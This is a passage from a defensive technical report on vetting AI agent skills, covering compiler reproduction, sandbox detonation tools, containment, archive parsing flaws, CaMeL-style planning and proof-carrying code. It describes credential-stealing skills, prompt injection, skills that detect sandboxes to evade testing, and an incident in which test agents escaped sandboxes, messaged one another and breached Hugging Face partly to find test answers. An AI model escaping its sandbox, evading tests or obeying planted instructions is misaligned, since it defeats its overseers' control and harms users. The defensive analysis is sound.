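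Wheeler's dissertation formally proves that, under these assumptions, equality implies that $A$ corresponds to $s$. Equality does not prove that $s$ is harmless, because a back door written openly in the compiler's source would be present in both $A$ and $B_2$, and the test would still pass.

A difference between the files proves less than a match does, because ordinary defects can also cause it. When Wheeler first tried the method on a small C compiler called tcc, the files differed because of such defects in tcc, and they matched after he dealt with them. He later applied the method successfully to GCC, a widely used compiler, and it also detected a deliberate attack of Thompson's kind in a Lisp compiler. The main practical obstacle is finding $T$, since some languages have only one complete compiler.

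Few people who install a skill need to go this far. Trusted reproduction depends on the reviewer's copy of Python, but Liao and colleagues assume that the publisher of a skill cannot alter that copy, which seems right. An attacker who could alter it would not need a poisoned cache. The concern is greater for people who build Python or the operating system it runs on.

### Building from a small seed

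Another answer to Thompson is to stop relying on an existing compiler. In a bootstrapped build, people start from a seed, a compiled program so small that someone can check every byte by hand. They use it to build a slightly more capable tool from source, use that tool to build the next, and so on up to a modern compiler.

The Linux distribution GNU Guix announced in 2023 that its more than 22,000 packages were now built starting from a 357-byte program, called a seed. The seed does little more than convert numbers typed as text into the bytes of a program. It is used to build simple assemblers (programs that translate written instructions into machine code), which lead to a minimal C compiler and then to old and current versions of GCC, so nobody has to trust a large compiler that was compiled on an unknown machine.

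Although the seed is small, a reviewer who wants the full benefit has to read the much larger source for all the later steps. Guix also needed a ready-made interpreter to run the build scripts, and a working operating system kernel and processor. The two approaches work well together because a compiler built from a seed is a good choice for $T$.

### Where matching runs out

If the source is missing, there is nothing to compile. Chen, Xie and Li found 228,578 compiled Python files on PyPI, of which 28,193 (12%) had no matching source in the same package. Of the unmatched files made for recent versions of Python, about two-thirds were leftover caches, which Python's normal import system won't load without their source. The other third were stand-alone compiled modules, which Python will load.

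Attackers have used compiled files without source. In April 2023 ReversingLabs reported a malicious PyPI package, fshec2, that ran its code directly from a compiled file. According to Dark Reading's *Novel PyPI Malware Uses Compiled Python Bytecode to Evade Detection*, the package had two unremarkable source files and a third file, `full.pyc`, that collected user names and folder listings and fetched commands from a server. Trusted reproduction could not have exposed it because there was no source to compare, but a rule against compiled files without source would have kept it out.

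A program can also load code in ways that the checker does not follow. Liao and colleagues tested three less common ways of loading a cache, with 50 examples of each. Trusted reproduction detected every substitution in two of the groups, where each cache had source beside it. In the third, a custom loader ran a compiled file that had no source, and trusted reproduction gave no verdict on any of the 50. The execution graph could not show which file would run either. EAV holds such packages for review, so someone has to decide whether the skill needs its own loader. Most skills, including one that tidies up text, do not need one.

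Even a perfect match shows only that the compiled file corresponds to the source, not that the source is safe. If the publisher of the formatting skill had openly included code in `utils.py` to steal environment variables, the cache would match the script exactly and every rebuild would give the same result. Someone still has to read the script and object. That requires source that people can read, unlike the test files in the xz repository.

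## What does running the file in a sandbox show, and what does it prevent?

A sandbox makes it less risky to run a program that people cannot read. Teams use sandboxes for detonation, which means running a suspect file before approval to record what it does, then discarding the sandbox. Because an approved file may still be harmful, they also use sandboxes for containment, to limit the damage it can do in daily use.

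A detonation sandbox, which is used to observe what a file does, should contain plenty of fake data that looks worth stealing, because a harmful program may do nothing if it finds nothing to steal. A containment sandbox, which is used to limit damage, should instead hold as little of value as possible.

### How SkillDetonate runs a skill

A traditional malware sandbox starts a program and logs its system calls, which are requests to the operating system to open a file, start another program or contact a server. Running a skill also requires an agent, because much of a skill is prose that only a model will act on. SkillDetonate, which Ji and colleagues published in July 2026, gives the skill to a coding agent (opencode with a DeepSeek model) inside an isolated container. The verdict depends on the logged system calls, not on the agent's opinion of the skill.

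Some skills create their real instructions only after they start running. The shipped SKILL.md may be harmless, while a script unpacks a second instruction file that did not exist during review. SkillDetonate therefore treats every file that the skill creates in its own folder as part of the skill. When a new instruction file appears there, the tool passes it to the same agent session to follow.

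Because harmless skills also read credentials and contact servers, SkillDetonate marks sensitive data and follows the marks. It handles each request for a file in one of three ways:

- If the file belongs to the skill, the program gets the real contents.
- If the file is on a list of sensitive ones, such as private keys, the program gets a unique marker like `#data7` instead of the secret.
- For anything else, the program gets the answer that no such file exists.

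The marks then spread by two rules:

$$\text{read}(p,x) \wedge x \in M \Rightarrow p \in M \qquad\quad \text{write}(p,y) \wedge p \in M \Rightarrow y \in M$$

Here $p$ is a running program, $x$ and $y$ are files, and $M$ is the set of everything marked so far. A program that reads a marked file becomes marked, and so does every file it writes from then on. Security researchers call this taint tracking. Compression and encryption don't remove a mark, because the rules ignore the contents of the files. The rules can also mark too much, since an unrelated log that a marked program writes is marked too.

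Tracing data through the model's context requires a different method, because system calls do not show which sentence influenced which. The method is to look for the marker in the model's output. The model never had the real secret, so if `#data7` appears in something it writes, that text must have come from the file.

SkillDetonate checks the result against two policies. The first forbids sending marked data to any server that is not on a trusted list. The second forbids the skill from writing outside permitted folders and from installing or running programs from untrusted sources.

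### A dummy credential, step by step

Suppose the compiled copy in the formatting skill does not match `utils.py` and also looks for a file named `.env`, where developers often keep access keys.

1. The agent receives the task "tidy this letter", reads SKILL.md and runs `format_text`. Python loads the compiled copy.
2. The hidden code opens `.env` and receives `#data7`. SkillDetonate marks the Python process.
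3. The code compresses what it received and saves it in a temporary file. The characters `#data7` no longer appear there, but the file is marked because a marked process wrote it.
4. A second program opens the temporary file and becomes marked too.
5. The second program connects to a server that is not on the trusted list, and SkillDetonate reports a leak.

The letter still comes out tidy, so a user would have noticed nothing. The tester learns that the skill leaks credentials without reading any bytecode. (The copy that Trail of Bits built took environment variables instead of a file, so a tester would want dummy values there as well.)

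### Results and cost

Ji and colleagues tested SkillDetonate on 150 constructed malicious skills and 622 real ones. They tested each skill in its original form, with the suspicious parts rewritten, and with the harmful part packed so that it was only unpacked at run time. For comparison, they ran Cisco's scanner and had the same agent assess each skill.

| Measure | SkillDetonate | Cisco's scanner | Agent's opinion |
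|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed skills caught: original | 98.0% | 64.0% | 55.3% |
| Constructed: rewritten | 96.7% | 5.3% | 52.0% |
| Constructed: packed | 95.3% | 24.0% | 78.7% |
| Real skills caught: original | 87.6% | 98.6% | 84.1% |
| Real: rewritten | 83.8% | 10.1% | 79.4% |
| Real: packed | 90.5% | 9.6% | 56.6% |
| Harmless skills flagged | 2.0% | 11.3% | 14.0% |
| Time per skill | 153 s | 21 s | 38 s |

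SkillDetonate detected an average of 97% of the constructed malicious skills and 87% of the real ones. Cisco's scanner did better on undisguised real skills, detecting 99% of them, but it detected only 10% after they were rewritten. Rewriting barely changed SkillDetonate's detection rate because a skill that steals a secret still has to read it and send it.

Without the marks, SkillDetonate caught almost as many constructed attacks but flagged 16% of harmless skills. When it did not follow instructions that appeared at run time, its detection rate for packed skills fell from 95% to 30%.

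If 1% of a marketplace's skills are malicious, an 87% detection rate and a 2% false positive rate mean that about 31% of flagged skills are malicious. That is far better than one in twelve, the best result in October's test among scanners that flagged any harmless skills. However, the 2% comes from only 50 harmless skills in three forms each, all from the constructed set. If the false positive rate were actually 6%, only about 13% of flagged skills would be malicious.

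The figure for real skills has a similar weakness. The researchers left out 81 of the 703 skills in the original collection because they could not reproduce the harmful effects of those 81 in a single Linux sandbox. If SkillDetonate had missed all of them, its detection rate on the undisguised skills would be about 78%. A Linux sandbox is presumably poorly suited to testing Mac malware like that of ClawHavoc.

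Running a skill in a sandbox takes 153 seconds and about 14,100 tokens, so a team can easily run each skill once before installing it. Running all 85,130 skills that Yang and colleagues collected from ClawHub would take about 151 days in one sandbox, or about a day in 150 sandboxes.

Most of the misses among real skills happened because the agent read the harmful instruction and did not follow it. Other missed skills needed a live server or an account that the sandbox lacked, and a few ran past the 15-minute limit. A cautious agent is therefore a poor choice for sandbox testing, because its refusal leaves no evidence and the user's own agent might not refuse.

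Ji and colleagues also warn that a skill can instruct the agent to work out whether it is in a sandbox, or include text that persuades it to skip the harmful step during the test. They suggest testing with varied prompts, more realistic environments and an agent built to carry out every instruction. They don't expect these measures to solve the problem completely.

### What a clean run leaves untested

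Consider a program with this logic:

```
tidy the text
if today is 1 March 2027 or later:
    send out the .env file
```

A tester who runs it in December 2026 sees a tidy letter and nothing else. The monitoring may be perfect, but the last line never runs. If $R$ is the set of paths through the program that ran during the test and $H$ is the set of harmful ones, a clean result shows at most that

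$$R \cap H = \varnothing$$

The program is safe only if $H$ itself is empty. If each run has a chance $q$ of triggering the harm, $n$ independent runs all come out clean with probability $(1-q)^n$. Until 1 March $q$ is zero, so repeating the test before then adds no evidence that the program is safe.

The tester could expose a date trigger by setting the sandbox's clock forward, but would have to suspect such a trigger and choose a late enough date. Other triggers are harder to guess. The malicious code in the Bybit theft acted only on Bybit's wallet, so a test with any other wallet would have found nothing malicious. Someone who could read the code would find either trigger quickly.

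Ordinary test runs cover little of a skill. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran nearly all of 6,309 skills from two marketplaces. Half contained evidence that they could run shell commands, but only about one in twelve was seen doing so. In one family of skills, a setup script was written to change the agent's permanent configuration, but the agent never ran it because no other file mentioned it. Liu and colleagues likewise found skills with dormant or incomplete code that did nothing visible when run, in another version of their study, *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026).

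The opposite error is to blame the skill for something the agent does anyway. Pandey and colleagues also ran the agent without the skill in a small group of cases. It used a shell and read environment variables every time, so those two signs could not show what the skill had added.

### Creating the conditions for hidden behavior

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *SkillSentry*, treat detonation as a controlled experiment. Their tool first reads the package for behavior that its advertised job does not need, and for whatever might trigger it. It then builds two nearly identical environments, one of which contains an extra decoy such as a fake credential. The agent does the same task in both, with and without the skill, which makes four runs. For each environment $w$, the tool computes

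$$\Delta_w = E(w, \text{skill}) \setminus E(w, \text{no skill})$$

where $E$ is the set of completed effects, such as a deleted file or a sent request. Subtracting the run without the skill removes whatever the agent would have done anyway. Comparing the two environments shows whether the decoy set off something new.

One skill in the test was described as deleting temporary files only after the user confirmed. SkillSentry placed decoy files in the cleanup folder and gave no confirmation. The files were deleted in the run with the skill but not in the run without it. A scanner that only read the package had accepted that description.

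SkillSentry caught 96.1% and 94.7% of malicious skills in two collections and flagged 4.2% and 2.3% of harmless ones. When the researchers ran skills without first reading the package for clues, detection fell to 8% and 4%, because ordinary tasks rarely met the hidden conditions that trigger the malicious behavior.

Those low figures are hard to reconcile with SkillDetonate's 87%, since SkillDetonate took its real skills from one of the same two collections. Different standards of proof probably explain part of the gap. SkillSentry requires a completed effect that it can trace to a passage in the package, while SkillDetonate accepts any forbidden flow of data. Whatever the explanation, a single detection rate for sandbox testing in general would mean little.

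Reading the package before running it took about 188,000 input tokens per skill on one collection. It also makes the sandbox test depend on a model's understanding of the package, which is weakest for compiled files. SkillSentry at least reports a test as "unresolved" if it could not reach the suspected behavior, and a team should not treat that as a pass.

### Four kinds of containment

Containment works without anyone predicting what a file will do, as long as the sandbox's boundary holds when the file does something unexpected. Whether it holds depends largely on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which carries out every program's system calls.

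| Type | Where the boundary is | Files | Network | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions | Rules that the computer's own kernel applies | The rules set which folders a program can read or change | Off, or through a filter | Readable unless a rule blocks them |
| Container | A separate view of the system on the same kernel | Its own files, plus folders the user shares | Depends on the firewall settings | Those the user passes in or leaves in shared folders |
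| Small virtual machine (microVM) | A separate kernel on simulated hardware | Its own disk, plus shared folders | The host computer can filter all traffic | As for a container |
| WebAssembly | A runtime program that executes a special compiled format | Only those the runtime provides | Only through functions the runtime provides | Only those the runtime provides |

Containers are convenient, but *Tracekit Box* (2026) notes that a kernel bug affects every container on the machine. An attacker inside a microVM would have to break out of the virtual machine, which is why cloud providers often use microVMs to run strangers' code. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) considers containers weaker than microVMs but does not rank Apple's Seatbelt restrictions against them, because the ranking depends on the attack.

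Stronger isolation can be excessive for small jobs. *Sandlock* (2026) argues that a container or microVM is too heavy for a Python script that runs for 50 milliseconds. Its alternative uses kernel restrictions and aims to start in under 10 milliseconds.

WebAssembly gives each program a private block of memory and no access to the rest of the computer by default. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) calls this isolation "bulletproof", which is too strong, because a runtime can have bugs and can grant too much. It also runs only programs compiled for it, so it suits a single tool better than an agent that needs a whole developer's toolbox. (The next section covers the checks that a runtime makes before it starts such a program.)

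All four depend on what the user allows. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) notes that a sandbox no longer protects completely if a skill can reach an unrestricted shell, a helper program outside the sandbox or an unfiltered channel.

### What coding agents allow by default

Claude Code and Codex both rely on operating-system restrictions for local work, but their defaults differ. The table is based on Anthropic's documentation and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

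| | Claude Code's sandbox | Codex on the user's computer | Codex in the cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| On by default | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can change | The working folder and a temporary folder | The workspace and temporary folders | Files in its own container |
| Can read | Almost the whole computer | Files, except those a rule blocks | Files in its own container |
| Network | No sites until someone approves them | Off | Off while the agent works |
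| Credentials | Readable unless the user lists them for protection | Readable unless a rule blocks them | Removed before the agent starts |

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start, so the agent's own file tools and any local tool servers run outside it. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default runs commands without it, though an administrator can make the program exit instead. For unattended work with permission prompts switched off, Anthropic advises running the whole agent in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox program.

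In a default Claude Code session, a compiled copy in the formatting skill that is unfaithful to its source could read the user's keys and send them anywhere, if the permission system let the script run. With the sandbox on, it could still read the keys but could send them only to an approved destination.

Both products also protect certain files inside the folders that an agent may change, including settings and, in Claude Code, the folder of installed skills. Without this protection, a sandboxed program could plant something that later runs outside the sandbox. Neither product protects the project's own source code, because the agent needs to edit it, so a reviewer still has to check what an unattended agent changed.

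Sandboxing varies among other agents, and descriptions of it quickly become outdated. In April 2026, *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) listed Google's Gemini CLI as running commands directly on the user's machine. By September, *Harness Engineering* (2026) described sandbox policies for Gemini CLI and a filter that removes credentials from the environment before each command.

Many users don't run their coding agents in a sandbox. In an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of 68 coding-agent users did. The respondents were largely Prasakis's own contacts, so the true share could be quite different.

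### Sandboxes that failed

The most serious documented sandbox failure happened during OpenAI's tests of its models' hacking skills. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says many of the test sandboxes had no internet access but could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. Agents found flaws in that service and used it to leave one another messages and to reach the internet. In July they broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, partly to look for answers to their test.

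The agents first reached the internet on 26 May. An internal team noticed some of this activity at the time, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not realize how significant it was. They had the service rebuilt, and agents were online again by 8 July. OpenAI uncovered the full story after an alert on 19 July, 54 days after the first breach.

The incident shows that any service a sandbox is allowed to reach is part of its boundary. This sandbox could be no more secure than the package service, which had its own internet access. The incident is weak evidence of how often a poisoned skill escapes, because the models were unusually capable and had reduced safeguards, and no malicious file was involved.

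Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions a separate case in which a pre-release model escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub. Ordinary sandbox settings can also fail. In November, *ParseGap* (2026) reported that one version of Codex ran some pre-approved commands without a sandbox, even when the user had chosen read-only mode.

### When the agent needs secrets and a network

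Some harm is possible even if every sandbox boundary holds. Suppose a skill publishes a project's release notes on GitHub. It needs an access token and a connection to GitHub, so the user allows both. A malicious script in that skill could then post the user's private files to a public GitHub page. The sandbox would allow this because GitHub is on the approved list. Claude Code's filter normally checks only the name of the site and does not examine encrypted contents.

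Pandey and colleagues found 397 skills, about 6% of their sample, with access to both credentials and the network. Most showed no sign of malice, and the researchers observed no leaks from them. But an attacker who took over such a skill, or fed it a misleading document, could use its network access to send the credentials out.

One remedy is to keep the real credential outside the sandbox. In *Tracekit Box*, the virtual machine holds only a placeholder, and a filter on the host computer replaces it with the real credential when a request goes to the right site. Claude Code offers a similar option. A stolen placeholder is useless outside the sandbox, but a program running inside can still make any request that the real credential permits.

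The remaining protection is least privilege, or granting only the access that a task needs. If an agent has five credentials and can contact four sites, there are 20 ways to send a credential to a site. Tying each credential to the one site that needs it reduces that to five. In Claude Code, the user has to list those sites, because otherwise the filter will supply a masked credential to every approved site. Tokens should also be limited in scope and duration, since one that can edit a single repository for an hour is much less useful to a thief than one that opens the whole account.

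Skills give users little help in deciding which permissions to grant. A skill's author can list the tools it uses, but the list pre-approves those tools without restricting others. Pandey and colleagues found such a list in only 770 of 6,061 skills, and 59% of the lists left out something the skill could do. Users therefore have to work out the permissions from the task. A skill that tidies a letter, for example, needs to read and change that letter, but doesn't need credentials or network access. If the sandbox enforces those limits and the skill can't break out of it, the worst an unfaithful compiled copy can do is spoil the letter, which the user can read before sending.

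## Which designs remove the need to read the file?

A sandbox limits the harm a compiled file can do but doesn't show what the file does. Some designs instead change what the receiver accepts, or what an accepted file is allowed to do, so that less depends on someone having read it.

### Refusing files that people cannot review

The simplest design is to refuse unreadable files, and ClawHub used to do this. An earlier version of OpenClaw's *Skill format* accepted only text-based files, which ClawHub recognized mostly by their extensions. It allowed scripts, settings files and SVG drawings (pictures stored as text) but not compiled programs or archives, so the formatting skill would have arrived without its compiled copy.

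The ban was still in force when Trail of Bits tested ClawHub in June 2026, but ClawHub has since dropped it. OpenClaw's current rules allow a skill to contain regular files with any extension, up to 50 MB in total. Users can preview text files as plain text and download the others unchanged. Security scanners receive the whole package, which is useful, but they may still fail to determine what a compiled file does.

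The documentation gives no reason for the change. In a publishing guide on ClawHub, a user told authors to remove all PNG, JPEG and GIF images, which shows one drawback of the ban. A skill that tidies text would be unaffected, but a skill for slide decks may need a template, and modern slide files are ZIP archives. Authors who rely on a compiled helper program would have to ship its source instead.

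A ban on binaries also doesn't ensure that people can read the remaining files. Anyone can encode a compiled program as a long string of letters and digits, which is valid text. A strict gate therefore needs rules about content as well as extensions, such as a limit on file length and a ban on unexplained encoded blocks. Even then, it will admit harmful instructions in plain English. Trail of Bits wrote a strict mode for Cisco's scanner, but it had no effect on the firm's own skill with the fictional company server, because that skill met the format's specification.

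If a skill needs compiled code, the receiver can build it from the author's source. The receiver then doesn't use the author's compiled file, so nobody has to compare the two. But building can itself be dangerous. Astral, the company behind the Python installer uv, explains that installing a Python package from source runs a build step that can execute any code the package's author chose, while installing a ready-made wheel needs no such step. Compiling `utils.py` is safer because Python translates the script without running it. For anything with a build script, a marketplace could do the build once in a disposable machine, but its users would then have to trust that build.

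Anthropic's Office skills already compile a small library on the user's machine, unless the temporary folder holds one with the right name. To get the full benefit of building locally, the script would have to build the library every time or keep its own copy where no other program can replace it.

### One archive, two sets of files

A reviewer can open every file in an archive and still approve the wrong ones if the reviewer's software unpacks the archive differently from the computer that installs it. Android had this problem until 2013. An Android app is a ZIP archive, and the ZIP format lets two entries have the same name. Android used one program to check an app's signatures and another to load its code.

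*Exploit (& Fix) Android "Master Key"* explains how the verifier and the loader treated duplicate entries differently. The verifier stored entries by name, so a later entry replaced an earlier one with the same name, and only the last had to match the signature. The loader kept both and used the first. An altered app could therefore pass verification with the original code and run different code. If the original app came from the phone's manufacturer, the altered one could get the manufacturer's privileges. NVD's *CVE-2013-4787 Detail* lists Android 1.6 through 4.2 as affected. Google found no apps in its store that exploited the flaw and changed the store's submission process to block them.

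Rejecting duplicate names fixes this flaw. Android's *APK signature scheme v2*, introduced in Android 7.0, goes further by signing the file as a whole, whereas the original scheme left parts such as the ZIP metadata unprotected. But a whole-file signature only detects changes made after signing, so an archive that was already ambiguous when its author signed it still has a valid signature.

Python's package installers turned out to have a similar problem in 2025. A ZIP archive describes its contents twice, in a short header before each file and in a directory at the end. Most installers start from the directory. To save time, the installer uv read the archive from the front while it was still downloading, so it would install a file that the directory did not list. Programs also interpreted the directory's recorded position differently. According to Astral, uv's developer, an attacker could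 have made an archive that looked harmless to a scanner but installed something malicious, even though the scanner and the installer received a file with the same hash.

This limits what a pinned hash can prove. If $a$ is the archive and $U_1$ and $U_2$ are two programs that unpack it, a matching hash shows that both received $a$. Approval of the unpacked files also requires

$$U_1(a) = U_2(a)$$

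Nobody can test every unpacking program, so the practical solution is to reject archives that different programs could unpack differently. PyPI's *Preventing ZIP parser confusion attacks on Python package installers* (2025) announced that the registry would reject archives with duplicate names, headers that don't match the directory, more than one end marker, or extra data after the end. Astral added similar checks to uv. Neither PyPI nor Astral found evidence that anyone had exploited these differences through PyPI.

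These rules disrupt very few projects. Of the 13,468 most popular projects that publish wheels, 13,460 had no problems. Four of the other eight had only left a file out of RECORD, the list of contents in each wheel. Under the packaging standard, installers are supposed to refuse a wheel whose files do not match RECORD, but most do not check. *PEP 815* (Schütze and Woodruff, 2025) confirms that neither uv nor pip, Python's standard installer, validates RECORD's hashes. PyPI planned to reject mismatched uploads from February 2026 and has since added more upload checks.

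The approach has to be repeated for each format. Alpha-Omega (2025) notes that Python has had several vulnerabilities in its handling of ZIP and tar archives since 2024, and Astral expects more disagreements over ZIP. A team that shares skills can avoid much of this by unpacking `formatter.zip` once, reviewing the resulting folder, and giving that folder to the agent. Unpacking does not help with files that people and models still interpret differently, such as the budget that displays a thousand and stores a million.

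### Who vouches for the description?

Sometimes the approved data has to stay in a form that people cannot read, like the transactions that Bybit's signers approved blind. Clear signing leaves the data unchanged and has the signing device display what it means. *Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026) announced an open standard for this on Ethereum, the blockchain Bybit was using, with the goal "What You See Is What You Sign".

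The standard, ERC-7730, relies on small files called descriptors. Sourcify's *Introduction to ERC-7730* gives the example of Tether, a digital currency with the symbol USDT. To send one USDT, a user signs a request that contains a four-byte code for the function, the recipient's address and the number 1000000. The wallet, meaning the program or device that signs, turns this into a readable message as follows:

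1. It finds the descriptor for Tether's contract, the program on the blockchain that will carry out the request. The descriptor lists the contract's exact addresses.
2. It matches the four-byte code to a function in the descriptor, here `transfer`.
3. It reads from the descriptor that the function means "Send", that the number is an amount of USDT, and that USDT has six decimal places.
4. It displays "Send", "Amount 1 USDT" and the recipient's name.

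If no function matches, wallets should, under the Ethereum Improvement Proposals standard, show the raw values with a warning such as "Unknown function", and must not apply an unrelated description.

The signer now depends on the descriptor, which anyone can write. A dishonest descriptor could label a payment "Claim reward". It could also hide information, because the standard lets a descriptor mark fields as never displayed. Hiding fields can be useful, since many are technical and would only distract the signer. The standard also has a safer option that hides a field but makes the wallet raise an error if the value is not on a list of expected ones.

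According to Sourcify, a descriptor's presence in the public registry does not mean it is safe. Auditors, wallet makers and others can examine a descriptor and sign an attestation that it faithfully represents the contract. The security firm Cyfrin published the first round of attestations. Each wallet chooses whose attestations to accept, and should also check whether they have been withdrawn. Somebody still has to read the contract's code, but one named expert can do it for everyone who uses that contract.

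That arrangement could give a few attesters a lot of power. *ERC-8283*, a proposal for a registry that nobody controls, warns that if wallets begin to block blind signing, the registry could become a bottleneck that decides which contracts people can use. In the forum discussion of *EIP-7730*, participants disagreed about what a wallet should do after an attestation is withdrawn. One thought it enough to stop showing the description, while another wanted a separate status for contracts found to be malicious. Without that status, a signer might mistake a contract known to be malicious for one that nobody has described yet.

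Descriptors also cannot express everything. The standard avoids a full programming language because wallets are small devices that should not run complicated code from strangers. Sourcify guesses that the standard can handle "maybe 99% of cases".

An AI agent's permission requests could use the same idea. The agent's software would insert the command's actual arguments into a template that someone had checked, producing a description such as "Send `letter.txt` to Dana", so the user would not have to rely on the model's summary. This works for tools with a few well-defined actions. For a shell command that runs a script, an accurate description such as "Run `utils.py`" would give the user almost no information.

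### Plans that a file cannot change

A file's contents can also be made less dangerous by denying them any authority over the agent. An ordinary agent chooses each action after reading the results of the previous ones. If $q$ is the user's request, $d_1$ to $d_t$ are the data read so far and $M$ is the model, the next action is

$$a_{t+1} = M(q, d_1, \dots, d_t)$$

Any of the data can therefore influence any later action. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), has the model write the whole plan from $q$ alone. Suppose the user asks the agent to tidy a letter and send it to Dana. The planning model, which never sees the letter, writes a short program:

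```
letter  = read_file("letter.txt")
tidied  = ask_reader("Fix the spacing and capitals", letter)
address = find_contact("Dana")
send_email(address, tidied)
```

The `ask_reader` step calls a second model, which reads the letter but has no tools. If the letter contains a hidden instruction to email the user's passwords to a stranger, the second model may be fooled, but it can only return the wrong text. The program has no step that reads passwords, and the letter cannot add one.

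Fixing the steps is not enough, because data can still determine the values those steps use. If the user had asked the agent to send the letter to the address at the top of the page, whoever wrote the page would choose the recipient. CaMeL therefore runs the program in its own interpreter, which records where each value came from and who may see it. Before a step with consequences, the interpreter checks these records against a policy. A policy might allow an email to an address from the user's contacts but require confirmation if the address came from an untrusted document.

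On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks with planted instructions, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with these guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an agent without the defense, and used nearly three times as many tokens. The seven-point drop in completed tasks is modest for a guarantee that does not depend on the model recognizing an attack. However, the guarantee does not prevent an injected sentence from making a summary false, and a user who has to confirm many steps may stop reading the requests.

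Agents lose more performance under this design when they have to look at something before they can decide what to do. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to agents that operate a computer through its screen, using a planner that writes out branches in advance for what might appear. These agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on a standard benchmark. The researchers also found that an attacker who controls what is on the screen can steer the agent down the wrong branch of a legitimate plan. Coding agents are probably a hard case too, because an agent told to "fix the failing tests" cannot list the files to edit until it has read the errors.

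### Can a skill be treated as data?

Skills pose a more basic problem because their purpose is to instruct the agent. A skill cannot work if the agent treats SKILL.md as data with no authority, but if the planning model reads the file as instructions, a malicious author can control the plan.

A reasonable compromise is to give the planner only SKILL.md, after someone has reviewed and pinned it, and to treat everything else as data, including the skill's pictures, the output of its scripts, any web pages it refers to, and any text the agent decodes. People would still have to read SKILL.md, but it is usually the shortest and clearest file in the package.

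Some models decoded an instruction in Chen and colleagues' encrypted skills and then obeyed it. In the layered version, a script decrypts the final message. Under this compromise, the plan might include a step that runs the script, but the decrypted sentence would come back as data and could not add any steps. The simpler Caesar cipher is harder to handle because the encoded line is in SKILL.md itself, where the planner reads it and may decode it. The reviewer would therefore have to reject any SKILL.md that contains anything other than plain text. The separation would need to be tested on cases like these before anyone could assume it works on skills.

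The planner also needs limits on which actions a skill can request. For the formatting skill, the user's software could offer only two actions, reading the letter and saving the tidied version. A malicious SKILL.md could then lead to a plan that ruins the letter, but not one that sends an email.

None of this controls compiled code. CaMeL's interpreter can inspect the planner's program, but it cannot inspect what happens inside a bundled script, which is a single step in that program. An unfaithful copy of `utils.py` would still run, so each tool also needs a sandbox.

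### Code that arrives with a proof

For compiled code, there is a more ambitious idea, in which the supplier proves that the program obeys the receiver's rules. George Necula and Peter Lee proposed this in 1996 and called it proof-carrying code. It has four parts:

- The safety policy says what the program may do. The receiver writes it.
- The verification condition is a mathematical statement that is true only if the program obeys the policy. The receiver's software generates it from the compiled program.
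- The proof shows that the verification condition is true. The supplier provides it.
- The checker goes through the proof line by line. It belongs to the receiver, and it can be small because checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

Take a program that reads a text of $n$ characters, stored as `a[0]` to `a[n-1]`:

```
i = 0
while i < n:
    read a[i]
    i = i + 1
```

The policy allows the program to read these $n$ characters and no other memory. The supplier adds a hint that $0 \le i \le n$ every time the loop begins, and the receiver's software then generates three statements:

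$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Start:}\quad & n \ge 0 \;\Rightarrow\; 0 \le 0 \le n \\
\text{Read:}\quad & 0 \le i \le n \,\wedge\, i < n \;\Rightarrow\; 0 \le i < n \\
\text{Repeat:}\quad & 0 \le i \le n \,\wedge\, i < n \;\Rightarrow\; 0 \le i+1 \le n
\end{aligned}
$$

The first statement is that the hint is true at the start, the second that each read is within bounds, and the third that the hint stays true for the next round. All three are easy to prove. If the programmer had written `i <= n` by mistake, the loop would also read `a[n]`, one place past the end. Proving the second statement would then mean deriving $i < n$ from only $i \le n$. No such proof exists, because $i$ could equal $n$, so the receiver would reject the program.

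The supplier does not have to be trustworthy. A wrong hint makes one of the statements unprovable. The receiver also does not need a signature to guard against unsafe changes. If someone alters the program after the supplier has written the proof, the receiver's software generates new statements from the altered program, and the old proof will either fail or show that the altered program is also safe.

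Necula and Lee tested the method on small programs that filter network traffic. Checking a proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the programs then ran at full speed with no further checks. In 2001, Necula and Rahul reported a more compact form of proof that averaged 12% of the size of the code, about a thirtieth the size of earlier proofs.

Two difficulties kept the method from spreading. Producing the proofs was practical mainly for simple properties that a compiler could prove automatically. The receiver's software was also more complex than the idea suggests. Andrew Appel pointed out in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (2001) that one program for generating the conditions had about 23,000 lines of C, and a mistake in any of them could let an unsafe program through.

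### WebAssembly and eBPF

Two widely used systems check compiled code before it runs and don't require a full proof from the supplier. WebAssembly, the sandbox format described earlier, has a validator that confirms in a single pass that each instruction receives values of the right type and that jumps go only to permitted places. Linux uses a stricter check for eBPF, a system that lets small programs run inside the kernel. Its verifier follows the possible paths through a program and tracks the range of values each variable could have.

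| | Supplier provides | Checked before running | Checked while running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-carrying code | Program, hints and proof | Everything in the policy | Nothing |
| WebAssembly | Program with declared types | Types and jumps | Memory bounds |
| eBPF | Program with type information | Types, memory bounds, and whether the program finishes | Very little |

WebAssembly's validator accepts the loop with the `i <= n` mistake because the types are correct. When the program runs, the extra read fails only if it falls outside the program's whole block of memory. Usually `a[n]` is inside the block, so the program reads its own unrelated data. This runtime check is enough to protect the rest of the computer, which is what WebAssembly is for. The eBPF verifier would reject the loop unless it could prove that every read is in bounds.

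Because it is so strict, the verifier also rejects safe programs when it cannot prove they are safe, and developers often have to rewrite working code to satisfy it. Sun and Su, in *Prove It to the Kernel* (2025), partly returned to Necula's idea. When their modified verifier cannot establish a fact, a program outside the kernel looks for a proof and the kernel only checks it. This let Linux accept nearly four in five of 512 safe programs that the ordinary verifier had rejected.

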